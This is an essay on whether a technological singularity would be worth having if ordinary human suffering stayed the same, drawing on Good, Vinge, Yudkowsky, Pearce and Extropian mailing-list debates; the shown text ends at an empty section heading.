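# Would a Technological Singularity Be Worth Having If Human Suffering Stayed the Same?

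## The early singularity writers and what they hoped for

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence, after which nobody can predict the future by extending present trends. Writers borrowed the word from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero, because they expected forecasting to break down too. A statistician set out the main argument in the 1960s, and a science-fiction writer later made the word popular. By the 1990s a small movement of technologists, many of them in California, was arguing by email about how to bring about a singularity and why anyone should want one.

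### The intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a statistician then working in Oxford, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. By "ultraintelligent" he meant far surpassing even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human engineer could. That machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

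By definition, a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task also surpasses them at designing machines. The open questions are whether anyone can build the first such machine and whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Good took the second for granted and wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. On the first, he guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, they could probably reach ultraintelligence for double the cost. He was responding to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that nobody would stop at one man's intelligence.

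Worley's later *Singularitarian FAQ*, an introduction for people who already knew some futurist ideas, illustrates this feedback with numbers. Worley imagines that programmers write a generally intelligent AI and teach it to design computer processors. The AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own and moves onto it. Running at double speed, it finishes the next doubling in half the time, and so on. If the first round takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three. Ten rounds take just under two years and leave the machine running at 1,024 times its original speed. Since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never passes 2, any number of doublings fits inside two years. This is what Worley means by describing the singularity as a time of infinitely fast progress.

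That sum depends on each round taking half as long as the one before. Suppose each round instead takes *r* times as long. When *r* is below 1, all the rounds together take less than 1/(1 − *r*) years, which is ten years if *r* is 0.9. If each new design is twice as hard as the last, the added difficulty cancels the gain in speed, so *r* equals 1 and the machine's speed doubles once a year. That is ordinary exponential growth, with no date at which the speed becomes infinite. When *r* is above 1, growth slows down. Factories would also have to speed up along with the designer, and Worley relied on nanotechnology, the construction of objects at the scale of molecules, to make that possible. Physical limits on computing would eventually end the series in any case, so "infinitely fast" is at best shorthand for "too fast for people to follow".

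Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the idea its usual name. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He saw four routes to it:

- computers that "wake up" with superhuman intelligence;
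- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge explained the speed-up by comparing it with evolution. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try each change out in the world. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to run such trials much faster again would be as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

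Vinge added a distinction that is missing from Worley's processor example. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that merely runs very fast. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind, though he admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to a single human insight. Faster processors alone give only the weak kind. When later writers speak of superintelligence, they mostly mean something closer to the strong kind, a mind far more capable than any human across nearly all intellectual tasks. Writers of the 1990s also called such minds "Powers".

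Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that had not yet ended at the close of 2026.

### Two meanings of the word

Some people use "singularity" more loosely, to mean technical progress so fast that it transforms the world, whether or not superhuman intelligence drives it. This use is older than Vinge's. He quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalling a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about ever-accelerating technology and an approaching singularity beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge thought von Neumann was thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it the world would only get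 "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Vinge also described how that lesser future might come about. Engineers would fail to automate hardware design, improvement would level off, and people would end up with very powerful machines that never wake up. He wrote that people would probably regard this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

An ordinary person can expect different things from these two events. Very fast technical progress means more food, better medicines and cheaper energy, which people already want, although somebody still has to see that the poor get them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who became the movement's chief theorist, allowed for a singularity of this kind. His *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) describes a "relatively weak" version in which enormously accelerated economic growth eliminates poverty and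 hunger.

Vinge's singularity does not in itself bring such relief. It is a change in who does the most capable thinking on the planet, and its effect on a person with malaria or no income depends on what the new minds want and whether anyone can direct them. Vinge doubted that anyone could. He wrote that a machine of the sort Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The bad outcomes he considered included human extinction and a world where human-level minds serve as components of larger ones. In the best outcome he could imagine, humans would become their own successors and live as long as the universe allows, and anyone who chose to stay as they were would be treated benignly. Even then, he thought the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil.

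Vinge thought that if a singularity was possible, it would happen, because every advance in automation gives an economic, military or artistic advantage to whoever makes it first. A law against it would only give that advantage to someone else. On this view, people can hope to influence how a singularity begins, but whether they want one matters much less. Vinge did not campaign for a singularity, and the debate over whether to want one is mainly among his readers.

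### Transhumanists, Extropians and Singularitarians

Most of those readers were transhumanists. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957, and the philosopher Max More later gave it its modern sense. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) writes that transhumanists share humanists' trust in reason and concern for human well-being, but go further by refusing to accept ageing and death as inevitable.

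More's branch of the movement was the Extropians, a largely libertarian group that grew up around *Extropy*, a magazine he and Tom Morrow started in 1988. They used "extropy", as the opposite of entropy, to mean a system's intelligence, order and capacity for improvement. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) described the group as a mixture of Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek's economics, science fiction and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), with its own T-shirts, handshake and greeting, "Upward and Outward!".

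The group's email list had more lasting influence than the magazine. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, dates the list to 1991 and calls it the most popular service of the Extropy Institute, which he led. The list also drew in people from well outside the Extropian circle, and Hanson (1998) describes one example in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Robin Hanson, an economist, thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much to test the idea, so he invited 34 people, including Good, More and Yudkowsky, to comment on it, and thirteen did. Vinge replied to them, and then for two weeks in September 1998 he and the commentators debated on the Extropians list with anyone who wanted to join.

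In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur who paid for much of its early work, and Sabine Atkins. Its first purpose was to build the AI that would start an intelligence explosion. Its emphasis later moved to the dangers of such an explosion, and it came to describe its task as working out how to make the consequences good. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

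A few others appear often in the debate. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, set out to build general intelligence himself. Samantha Atkins, a software engineer, posted frequently on the email lists and was often critical. James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, became secretary of the World Transhumanist Association and pressed fellow transhumanists to take equality and democratic politics seriously.

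The word "Singularitarian" has changed its meaning more than once. According to steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, in *Singularitarianism*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, the Extropian Mark Plus coined the word, and Yudkowsky later made it more specific. The definition he inherited covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. Yudkowsky used it for someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence by technology is desirable and who works to that end. He rated helping when a chance comes up as 25 per cent commitment, looking for chances as 50, and planning and creating them as 80.

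*The Singularitarian Principles* is mostly a commentary on this definition. Yudkowsky treated four of his principles as part of the word's meaning and the rest as descriptions of what supporters tend to think. One of the defining four, Ultratechnology, requires that the singularity be a natural event that people bring about with machines or medicine. Someone who expects it through destiny or a divine plan may join in but should keep that belief out of the engineering. One of the descriptive principles, Nonsuppression, is that supporters should not try to ban one another's technologies. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead to a short planetary war but still opposed banning it, partly because a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists.

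### Why anyone should want a singularity

Philosophers distinguish instrumental value, which a thing has because of what it brings about, from final value, which it has for its own sake. Someone who buys a train ticket to visit an old friend wants the ticket for the sake of the visit, so if the friend is away, the ticket is worth nothing to her. She wants the time with her friend for its own sake. We can test whether a thing has final value by asking whether there would still be a reason to want it if it led to nothing else.

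Good valued intelligent machines for what they could do for people. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, so that nobody would need to work. He thought the result could be utopia or extermination, depending on the machines, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Six years later, he estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine. Someone had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more, and Good suggested a million times that for the machine, a "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He also warned that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might make the human race redundant, and its value could then be an enormous negative number.

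More was equally clear that extropians favoured technology in general for its benefits and did not pursue technical advance for its own sake. But in the same document he called humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence", which a reader could take to mean that technology had a quite different purpose. More intended people to move beyond this stage themselves, by improving their own bodies and minds. Others later asked whether it mattered that people made the transition at all.

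The plainest promise to ordinary people is in the FAQ. Worley conceded that nobody knows what life after a singularity would be like, but said Singularitarians expect general enlightenment and an end to pain and suffering, with people free to live forever or to die when they choose. Worley added that this nearness to utopia has a lot to do with why they want a singularity. Worley also rated the chance of things going wrong as high for the time being, and gave the worst case as the end of all computation in the universe. Worley's second reason for caring about the singularity was that it is coming anyway and somebody ought to make it safe, which a person could accept without hoping for anything from it.

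Yudkowsky deliberately left open why someone might support the singularity. A Singularitarian could see it as a means to some greater end, think it merely better than the alternatives, or help out of curiosity. He also described it as a personal goal that each supporter would keep pursuing even if every other supporter died. A goal in this sense need not have final value, since people can pursue a goal, such as buying a ticket, only as a means to something else. His individual principles include more specific motives, such as endless growth for every human being (Apotheosis), respect for intelligence as such (Intelligence), and a readiness to see humanity give way to something better (Solidarity). Under Globalism, supporters are expected to share whatever fate awaits everyone else.

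Yudkowsky thought the singularity's supporters were held together by "shared ulterior motives". He imagined Alice, who has money, Bob, who has a plan, and Carol, who has the skill to carry it out. Alice pays Bob and Bob hires Carol, but each is using the other two to reach their own goal. They don't have to agree on why the goal is worth reaching. Yudkowsky thought that even beliefs about what follows the singularity should make little difference to what a supporter does now. Someone who expects it to end hunger through economic growth should divide her efforts about the same way as someone who expects the whole planet to become computing machinery.

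That is plausible as long as creating greater minds also ends hunger. If it doesn't, Alice and Bob may find that they wanted different things all along. A singularity that leaves people hungry gives Alice nothing if she paid because she wanted them fed, but it gives Bob everything he worked for if he wanted greater intelligence to exist.

Suppose technology produces minds far greater than ours while ordinary suffering, meaning the pain, want, illness, oppression and early death that people now live with, stays the same. On the relief view, that singularity would not be worth having, because a singularity is worth having only if it improves the conditions in which people live. On the intelligence view, it might be, because greater intelligence has final value, or is at least the right goal until we know what does. On the succession view, the passage from humans to greater minds is what matters,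 even if humans gain nothing from it or die out.

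## What "unchanged suffering" and "worth having" mean

Ordinary suffering could continue after a singularity for three reasons. The new minds might take no interest in most people, a few people might keep the gains for themselves, or nearly everyone might grow richer and feel no better.

### Three ways suffering could stay the same

Yudkowsky's essay *Singularity Analysis* (1998) lists sixteen reasons why superintelligences might leave the human world more or less alone. In the one he called "leakage", they find our universe inhospitable and easy to leave, so they go, leaving the world untouched except perhaps for a few strange artefacts. He gave this a moderate probability. He also considered superintelligences that stay on Earth but ignore people. In either case, a farmer who had malaria before the singularity would still have it afterwards.

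Indifferent minds leave people as they are only if they need nothing that people depend on. Yudkowsky thought that human survival depended largely on whether superintelligences need atoms for anything and whether they value humans. If they need atoms and don't value humans, everyone dies. If they neither need atoms nor value humans, people might still receive all the computing capacity they want, or they might be "left alone with our atoms". Only the last outcome leaves suffering unchanged. He wrote that he saw excellent arguments on both sides of these questions and had no idea what the answers were.

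Suffering could also continue because only a few people benefit. Joelle Renstrom (2018), in *It's the End of the World as We Know It*, argues that the genetic treatments some transhumanists propose against suffering would cost trillions and reach only the wealthy. The same could happen with the brain-computer links Vinge described if most people couldn't afford them. The wealthy would then suffer less, so total suffering would fall a little, but everyone else would suffer as much as before.

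Yudkowsky did not expect such a split. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, part of an exchange on the Extropians' email list, Yudkowsky (1999) said there was effectively zero chance that some humans would become Powers and keep their selves while the others died, because a person whose self survived would not kill fellow humans. Even if he is right about killing, a human Power could leave others poor without killing them, as rich people do today.

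The remaining possibility is that people get the wealth and it does not reduce their suffering. The philosopher David Pearce, who later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, gave the best-known reason for expecting this in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995). He argued that suffering is rooted in biology. Pain, anxiety and discontent drove our ancestors to do what spread their genes, so natural selection favoured them. The brain also has feedback mechanisms that stop most people from staying very happy for long, so they drift back towards their usual mood after a triumph or a windfall. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill. Pearce thought that most people would sometimes be bored, depressed or anxious even in a recreated Garden of Eden.

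His argument against relying on better material conditions has four steps:

1. When people's circumstances improve, their mood rises and then drifts back to a personal level, the "set point".
2. Genes fix that level.
3. Money, comfort and political reform do not change anyone's genes.
4. So they cannot make people feel lastingly better.

Pearce concluded that people would have to change the biology, first with better drugs and then by genetic engineering. He calls this the abolitionist project. People would still feel better or worse as things went well or badly, but their feelings would always be pleasant, so a setback would feel less good instead of bad. He expected the work to take about a thousand years.

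If Pearce is right, a singularity that gave everyone a house, a doctor and an income without changing their brains would leave them feeling much as they do now, while one that carried out his programme would end suffering altogether. His claim is about which uses of technology relieve suffering, so it gives no reason to think that a singularity could not relieve it.

The main objection is that set points can move. *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce's Abolitionist Project*, an unsigned essay whose author used AI assistance, points out that Pearce treats two ideas as one, since people may return to a usual mood even if genes don't fix that mood. The strongest support for a genetic set point is Lykken and Tellegen's 1996 twin study, which found that genes accounted for 44 to 52 per cent of the differences in well-being between people, while income, education, marriage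 and social status together accounted for less than 3 per cent. Against this, the essay cites Headey's work on a long-running German survey, in which people's life goals, religious practice and choice of activities had lasting effects on their well-being. Diener, Lucas and Scollon concluded in 2006 that set points can change and that people differ a good deal in how fast they adapt. If so, the second step of Pearce's argument fails and better circumstances can help permanently.

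The figures from twin studies are also weaker support than they seem. They measure how much of the difference among people living in broadly similar conditions genes explain. Height is highly heritable too, yet average height rose when children began to eat better.

Mood is only part of ordinary suffering. A mother whose child survives malaria may be no more cheerful than her neighbours ten years later, but her child is alive. Pearce mentions that powerful painkillers and surgical anaesthetics were unknown two hundred years ago, and that most people in rich countries now take freedom from physical pain for granted. He could reply that anaesthetics support his point because they act on the nervous system. But it takes a rich society to develop such drugs and supply them to everyone, so growing wealth and changing biology are not really separate ways to reduce suffering.

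*The Hedonistic Imperative (2026)*, a successor manifesto on Pearce's website, makes a milder claim. It says comfort, work and love have a surprisingly modest effect on average mood compared with what a higher set point could achieve. It also concedes that the genetics of suffering is vastly more complex than it seemed in 1995, with thousands of variants each making a small difference. On this version, wealth would still reduce suffering, but by less than people hope.

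People might also have the means to change their moods and decline to use them. Katherine Power (2006), in *The End of Suffering*, reports a British poll in which 72 per cent said they would not take a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side effects. She also quotes the psychiatrist Bruce Charlton, who thought a society of perfectly happy citizens would lose out to one whose citizens gave up happiness for wealth or status. Pearce answered that very happy people are harder to dominate, since low mood goes with submission. Charlton accepted that happy people can be motivated, but still expected a society that kept its citizens slightly less than happy and ready to make sacrifices for it to outcompete others.

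Suffering can stay the same for each person while the total grows. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The End of Suffering?*, expects suffering to continue even after a singularity, because population will grow until resources are scarce again. More people would live about as badly as before. Kaj Sotala replied in the comments that scarcity makes people suffer only because of how human minds work. A different mind could feel mildly good when hungry and very good when fed, and would still have a reason to look for food. How badly off a typical person is gives a more useful measure for judging a singularity than total suffering, because the total can rise through births alone, without anyone's life getting worse.

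Human extinction is a different case, because it would end human suffering rather than leave it unchanged, and everyone alive at the time would die early. Whether greater minds would be worth having may depend on whether they would exist alongside a suffering humanity or replace it.

### Worth having compared with what?

Whether a singularity is worth having depends on what would happen otherwise, just as a damp flat is worth having if the alternative is the street, but not if a dry one is available next door. Without the singularity, the present might continue, a later or better singularity might come along, or humanity might die out.

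"Unchanged" suffering has to mean as much suffering as there would have been without the singularity, not just as much as there is today. If poverty and disease would have kept falling anyway, a singularity that froze them at today's level would leave people worse off than they would otherwise have been.

A person can also want a singularity but not one that leaves suffering unchanged. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, posted to the Extropians' list, den Otter (1999) accepted only a singularity in which one becomes a Power oneself. He preferred no singularity to one that left people at the mercy of "posthuman Gods", and held that a rational person would do almost anything to delay it until he could make the transition himself. That standard is selfish, but an altruist can make the same kind of comparison. If a singularity in 2030 would not relieve suffering and would prevent one in 2060 that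 would, the altruist has a strong reason to wait.

Billy Brown, another member of the list, thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving advanced technology even without an early superintelligent AI. In the same thread, Brown (1999) still wanted to hurry, because the longer it takes to reach practical immortality, the more people will die first. That is a good reason to hurry if the singularity brings immortality, but hurrying would save nobody if early death stayed as common as before.

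### The survival argument

Yudkowsky had a reason for haste that did not depend on relieving suffering. In the message den Otter was answering, he wrote that unless some kind of transhuman intelligence came very soon, "we're dead meat". He gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of making it.

The danger he had in mind was a war fought with nanotechnology. In January, Yudkowsky (1999) had explained in *Re: Major Technologies* why he expected one. He thought nanotechnology would be far more destructive than nuclear weapons, and that a country could develop it with less visible warning, gain more by using it and have a better chance of winning with a first strike. Fear of retaliation would therefore no longer keep the peace, and a nuclear power that felt threatened might attack before its rival was ready. He dismissed defensive nanomachines as "a pipe dream" against machines an army had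 designed to destroy.

His solution was a "seed AI", a program that would start below human intelligence and set off an intelligence explosion by redesigning itself. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for one to succeed and expected the war before 2015, so by his own central estimates the AI would arrive too late. His most optimistic date for his own project was 2006, and his earliest date for the war was 2003. *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky's programme for building the AI, therefore set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005. He thought a human being could become a Power in 2025 at the earliest, and more probably in 2040, so there was no time to wait for that.

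In a later message the same day, Yudkowsky (1999) called it "a fifty-fifty coinflip" whether the Powers would treat us kindly. But he thought a good result by this route was about ten times as likely as all other good outcomes combined. These estimates are consistent if the AI had about a 55 per cent chance of arriving in time. Half of that is about 27 of the 30 percentage points, and the other good outcomes make up the remaining 3.

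Let *p* be the chance that humanity survives a singularity and *s* the chance that it survives without one. If suffering is the same either way, nothing else differs, and a life with today's suffering is better than no life, people should want the singularity whenever *p* is greater than *s*. Yudkowsky's *p* was 0.5, and the reconstruction above makes *s* about 0.07 (3 points out of the remaining 45). Someone who agreed with him about the Powers but put *s* at 0.9, as Brown might have, would reach the opposite conclusion. The case for the singularity therefore depends almost entirely on the low estimate of *s* and does not require the singularity to relieve any suffering.

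Den Otter disputed both estimates. He thought Yudkowsky overrated the danger from nanotechnology and underrated the danger from Powers, and he suggested moving to Mars before the trouble started. Yudkowsky called the Mars plan impractical. He would rather face a Power than "ravenous goo", meaning nanomachines that devour everything they touch, because a Power might be benevolent. He also thought den Otter's policy was self-defeating. If everyone held out to become the first Power, they would sabotage one another, and no individual would have better than a one in a hundred chance of winning.

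Yudkowsky wanted to save the chance of a singularity as well as the human population. *The Plan to Singularity* defines failure as an event that sterilises Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System, which would rule out a singularity for good. A war that killed billions but left some survivors able to try again would "probably count as at least a partial failure". Someone who cares mainly about the people alive now would call that war a catastrophe whether or not anyone later built a superintelligence.

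The war did not come in 2003, by 2015 or by the end of 2026. One list member, Lyle Burkhead (1999), had told the participants that they were as far out of touch with reality as Scientologists. The AI researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, counts the nanotechnology forecast among Yudkowsky's clear misses. He adds that he chose his examples because they were bad ones, and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made this one. The failed dates remove the deadline, which was Yudkowsky's reason for accepting even odds instead of waiting for better ones. They don't prove that such a war is impossible, and *The Plan to Singularity* had allowed that both technologies might develop more slowly.

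Yudkowsky has since disowned his work from before 2003. Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky now thinks it virtually certain that AI with the wrong goals will kill everyone. That makes *p* almost zero, so the comparison that once led him to favor building the machine as fast as possible is now a reason not to build it.

### Adding up the value

Even people who agree on the comparison may disagree about what to count. A simple sum helps to keep the possible gains and losses apart:

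V = R + G + N + K + T − C

V is the value of the singularity compared with whatever would have happened without it. The other letters stand for:

- R, the relief of human suffering;
- G, new human goods that do not consist in relief, such as new art or knowledge;
- N, the net welfare of the new minds, meaning whatever is good in their lives minus whatever is bad;
- K, the final value of greater intelligence;
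- T, the value of the succession from humans to greater minds;
- C, the cost, including the money, the risks and the other things people could have done with the same effort.

Unchanged suffering means R = 0 when the comparison is with the present continuing. Suppose, for illustration, that G = 2, N = 6, K = 3, T = 1 and C = 4. Nobody has measured these quantities. The last column of the table shows the result if the new minds have miserable lives, so that N = −6.

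| What a person counts | Sum | V if N = 6 | V if N = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief only | R − C | −4 | −4 |
| Human welfare | R + G − C | −2 | −2 |
| The welfare of all minds | R + G + N − C | +4 | −8 |
| Everything | R + G + N + K + T − C | +8 | −4 |

Four people could accept every number in the first example and still split evenly on whether the singularity is worth having. They would disagree about whose welfare matters and whether anything besides welfare matters, so more facts about what the singularity would do would not settle the question. If the new minds are miserable, all four would reject it. Someone who counted everything would then have to value intelligence at more than 7, instead of more than 3, to favour it.

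G depends on why suffering stayed the same. If the new minds ignore people, G is probably close to zero and the total for human welfare falls to −4. If a few people keep the gains, G may be large, but only they benefit. If people grow richer but feel no better, G might include a lot of art and knowledge that doesn't improve their mood, and they would have to decide what that is worth to them.

Overlap between the terms could lead to double counting. A person who values the succession only because it produces greater intelligence has already counted that value under K and should set T at zero. Similarly, if another term already includes a harm to people or to the new minds, C must leave it out.

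The terms also change with the comparison. When the alternative is extinction, R is negative because people who survive go on suffering, and G is very large because it includes everything good in human life. If R were −5 and G were 20, with C still at 4, the total would be +11 for human welfare but −9 for relief alone. Someone who counted only the amount of suffering would therefore prefer extinction. This is a well-known difficulty for negative utilitarianism, the view that we should above all minimise suffering. Power reports that Pearce holds this view. The relief view avoids this difficulty because it requires better conditions for living people, and extinction would leave nobody alive.

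Some philosophers deny that such values can be added at all. They may think that no amount of new art makes up for a child's death by starvation, or that the worth of intelligence and the pain of an illness have no common unit. Charles Rubin (2008) raises a related problem in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, where he argues that remaking humanity would change what health and happiness mean in ways we cannot now foresee. If so, people today cannot reliably estimate G, because they do not yet know what their descendants would count as a good life. Someone persuaded by these doubts can still use the letters as a list of what to consider, but must compare the items by judgement instead of arithmetic.

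## Whether a singularity could leave suffering unchanged

Yudkowsky thought a singularity would be so large a change that it could hardly leave ordinary people as they are. If he was right, nobody will ever have to choose between relieving suffering and increasing intelligence, though imagining the choice might still help people find out what they value. His critics focused more on how gains spread from the people who first have them to everyone else, and there is now a good deal of evidence about that.

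### The argument that everyone would gain

In the principle he called Globalism, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that the first group to develop the key technology would control the universe while everyone else barely survived or died. He argued that an event could transform some people and pass others by only if its force were roughly comparable to the differences between people. He expected forces so much greater that those differences would not matter, and compared them to a tidal wave crossing a pond. He also argued that if the new minds respected human choices at all, they would respect everyone's.

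Yudkowsky called this "just my personal opinion" and said that if the evidence showed the first group would win everything, "a fact's a fact". The principle did not depend on his opinion being right. In his terms, someone who expects the first person copied into a computer to take all the gains, and who wants to be that person, is a "posthumanist" and not a Singularitarian.

Superintelligences could treat all humans alike without helping any of them, for example by leaving our universe or by using all of us for raw material. At best the argument rules out a split between winners and losers, and it doesn't clearly do that, because people could still control the superintelligences. If a few people owned them, those people could decide who benefits, even if there were enough for everyone. The important difference between the owners and everyone else would then be ownership, and it would matter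 more as the superintelligences grew more powerful.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *One humanity, all in the same boat*, argued that "we win together, or lose together." Hostile talk about foreigners on the Extropians' list had made him think of leaving, and he wanted to answer the charge that transhumanism is a kind of Social Darwinism in which the slow runners drop out of the race. If the whole world is worth a quadrillion dollars, he wrote, and an egalitarian superintelligence creates a quintillion dollars of new wealth, the old distribution becomes irrelevant. He thought the same of intelligence, since it hardly matters who has an IQ of 130 today and who has 90 if both can reach 180 in a few years.

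A quintillion is a thousand quadrillions, so the new wealth is a thousand times the old. About 6.2 billion people were alive in 2001, so an equal share would have been about $161 million each. The table shows what three people would own afterwards under different rules for dividing the gain, assuming none of them owns any part of the AI.

| How the new wealth is divided | Person who had nothing | Person who had $10,000 | Person who had $1 billion |
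|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | $161 million | $161 million | $1.16 billion |
| In proportion to what people already own | $0 | $10 million | $1 trillion |
| All to the AI's owners | $0 | $10,000 | $1 billion |

The gain is a thousandfold in every row, but only equal division makes the old distribution unimportant. Under equal division nobody is poor, although the billionaire still has seven times as much as the person who started with nothing. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on his initial description of the superintelligence as "egalitarian". His other example, wealth created by an altruistic human who had become superintelligent, assumes the answer in the same way.

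Some of the gain might spread even if the owners of the machines give nothing away. When machines make things cheaply, prices fall, and people who own no part of the machines can buy more. That helps people who have savings or something to sell. Someone whose only asset is her labour could lose if machines do the same work for less, and land could become more expensive if the new minds want it too.

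Yudkowsky also assumed that the singularity would happen quickly. He said that only someone "in severe hard takeoff denial" could see it as an argument for Social Darwinism. A hard takeoff is a very sudden rise to superintelligence, perhaps in hours or days. If the rise takes decades, the new wealth arrives gradually in a world that already has property law, borders and tax havens, and the people who own most at the start are well placed to own most of what follows.

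Some of the replies to his post were friendly but doubtful. John Grigg, a regular on the list, liked the idea of catching up with its cleverest members but thought he never would, because they would go on improving themselves while he studied. Samantha Atkins answered that copying knowledge from one mind to another would be "a piece of cake". That might close the gap if everyone could get the copies. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, doubted Yudkowsky's view that the arrival of AI would make people more tolerant. He thought new kinds of mind could not live in peace unless people were tolerant already. Similarly, people who do not share beforehand may build machines that do not share either.

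### Who might be left behind

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, expected most of humanity to take no part in a singularity. Drawing on physics, he argued that an equation may predict that some quantity will become infinite, but there is always a "resistive term", something like friction, that can keep it finite. His comment is the first in the collection Hanson assembled in 1998, and Nielsen's *Singularity* (1998) quotes it in full before criticising it.

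For example, suppose that technology grows at a rate equal to the square of its present level, so that dx/dt = x². Starting from 1, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If a small friction term, 0.001x³, is subtracted from the growth rate, it hardly matters at first, but it grows faster than x², and x levels off at 1,000. There is then no singularity in the mathematical sense, although technology still improves a thousandfold.

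Friction limits how far the process goes, but Benford needed another reason to think that most people would be left out. He suggested that power and equipment failures would interrupt any small group that tried to pull away. If some did get beyond view, most people would barely notice, and those who had gone would still need supplies and protection from "outraged humanity". Michael Nielsen, a physicist at Caltech, was not convinced. He thought a superintelligence might find ways around the obstacles, and he saw nothing to stop everyone else from following once someone had removed an obstacle.

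Nielsen took one useful idea from Benford: the time an individual needs to pass through a singularity may be quite different from the time a whole society needs. Each estimate would require its own argument. In a hard takeoff, one mind could go from human to superhuman ability in an afternoon, while a clinic in rural Chad might not benefit for another twenty years.

In his replies to the commentators, Vinge disagreed with Benford about the supplies. He thought the "transcendent critters" would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the "stay-behinds". That would be worse for the stay-behinds than Benford's version. If the new minds needed human farms and power stations, the people who ran them could ask for something in return, but if Vinge is right, they would have little to bargain with.

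Sandberg had written for the same collection about how technology spreads from rich groups to poor ones. Vinge replied that geography would matter much less than before, but that something like a third world might exist all over the planet, "perhaps even city block by city block", with acute social strains. He noted that in the past, places that were behind could sometimes catch up by installing the newest systems while richer places kept their old ones. He doubted that this would make much difference over the next thirty years, because new technologies would be so much better and so easy to install that even the owners of expensive old systems would have to switch. In his 1993 essay, Vinge had given another reason to expect a divide. As automation takes over more demanding jobs, he wrote, a smaller and smaller elite does the truly productive work. He expected this to happen before the singularity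 and considered it a sign that one was coming.

Vinge was describing progress without superhuman minds when he wrote of technical riches "never properly absorbed", so the remark isn't evidence that he expected a singularity to fail to help people. The idea of absorption is still useful, because an invention relieves no suffering until someone pays for it, delivers it and teaches people to use it.

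Hal Finney, a programmer, applied the idea to a world of powerful computers in a post to the Extropians' list (Finney 1998). He suggested that new ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. The result would be "social shear", with some people pushing ahead as fast as they could, others hanging back and others trying to hold society together. He added that shear strain often ends in catastrophe. Hanson answered that economic growth had long been like this. There have always been more ideas than people could carry out, he said, and the speed at which people can absorb change has long been one of the limits on growth. His answer is reassuring about the risk of a breakdown. But if absorption already limits growth, a flood of better ideas will not help poor people much sooner unless it also speeds up absorption.

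James Hughes made the most political version of the complaint in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002), which says that the singularity will raise a "techno-savvy elite" and most likely wipe out everyone else. He thought the idea appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it required no collective action. He also worried that libertarian transhumanists had little interest in solidarity between "posthumans" and "normals".

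Yudkowsky replied to the first version within two hours. He said that the charge contradicted the Singularity Institute's publications, his own *Principles* and the humanitarian reasons that most supporters gave for getting involved. He could think of only two people, including den Otter, who had hoped to save only themselves, and he said that very few others had agreed with them. He also objected that the Institute's work was itself collective action.

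Hughes kept the sentence about the elite in the March version. Yudkowsky showed that most supporters wanted a good result for everyone, but Hughes was predicting what would happen, and good intentions don't refute a prediction. Hughes gave little support for his prediction, though. His evidence was largely about the Extropians themselves, such as a poll in which more than 80 per cent of respondents were men and 56 per cent called themselves libertarians or anarchists. The makeup of the group that wanted a singularity is weak evidence of what one would do. In any case, an event that wiped out everyone outside the elite would not leave suffering unchanged.

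### The singularity that has already happened

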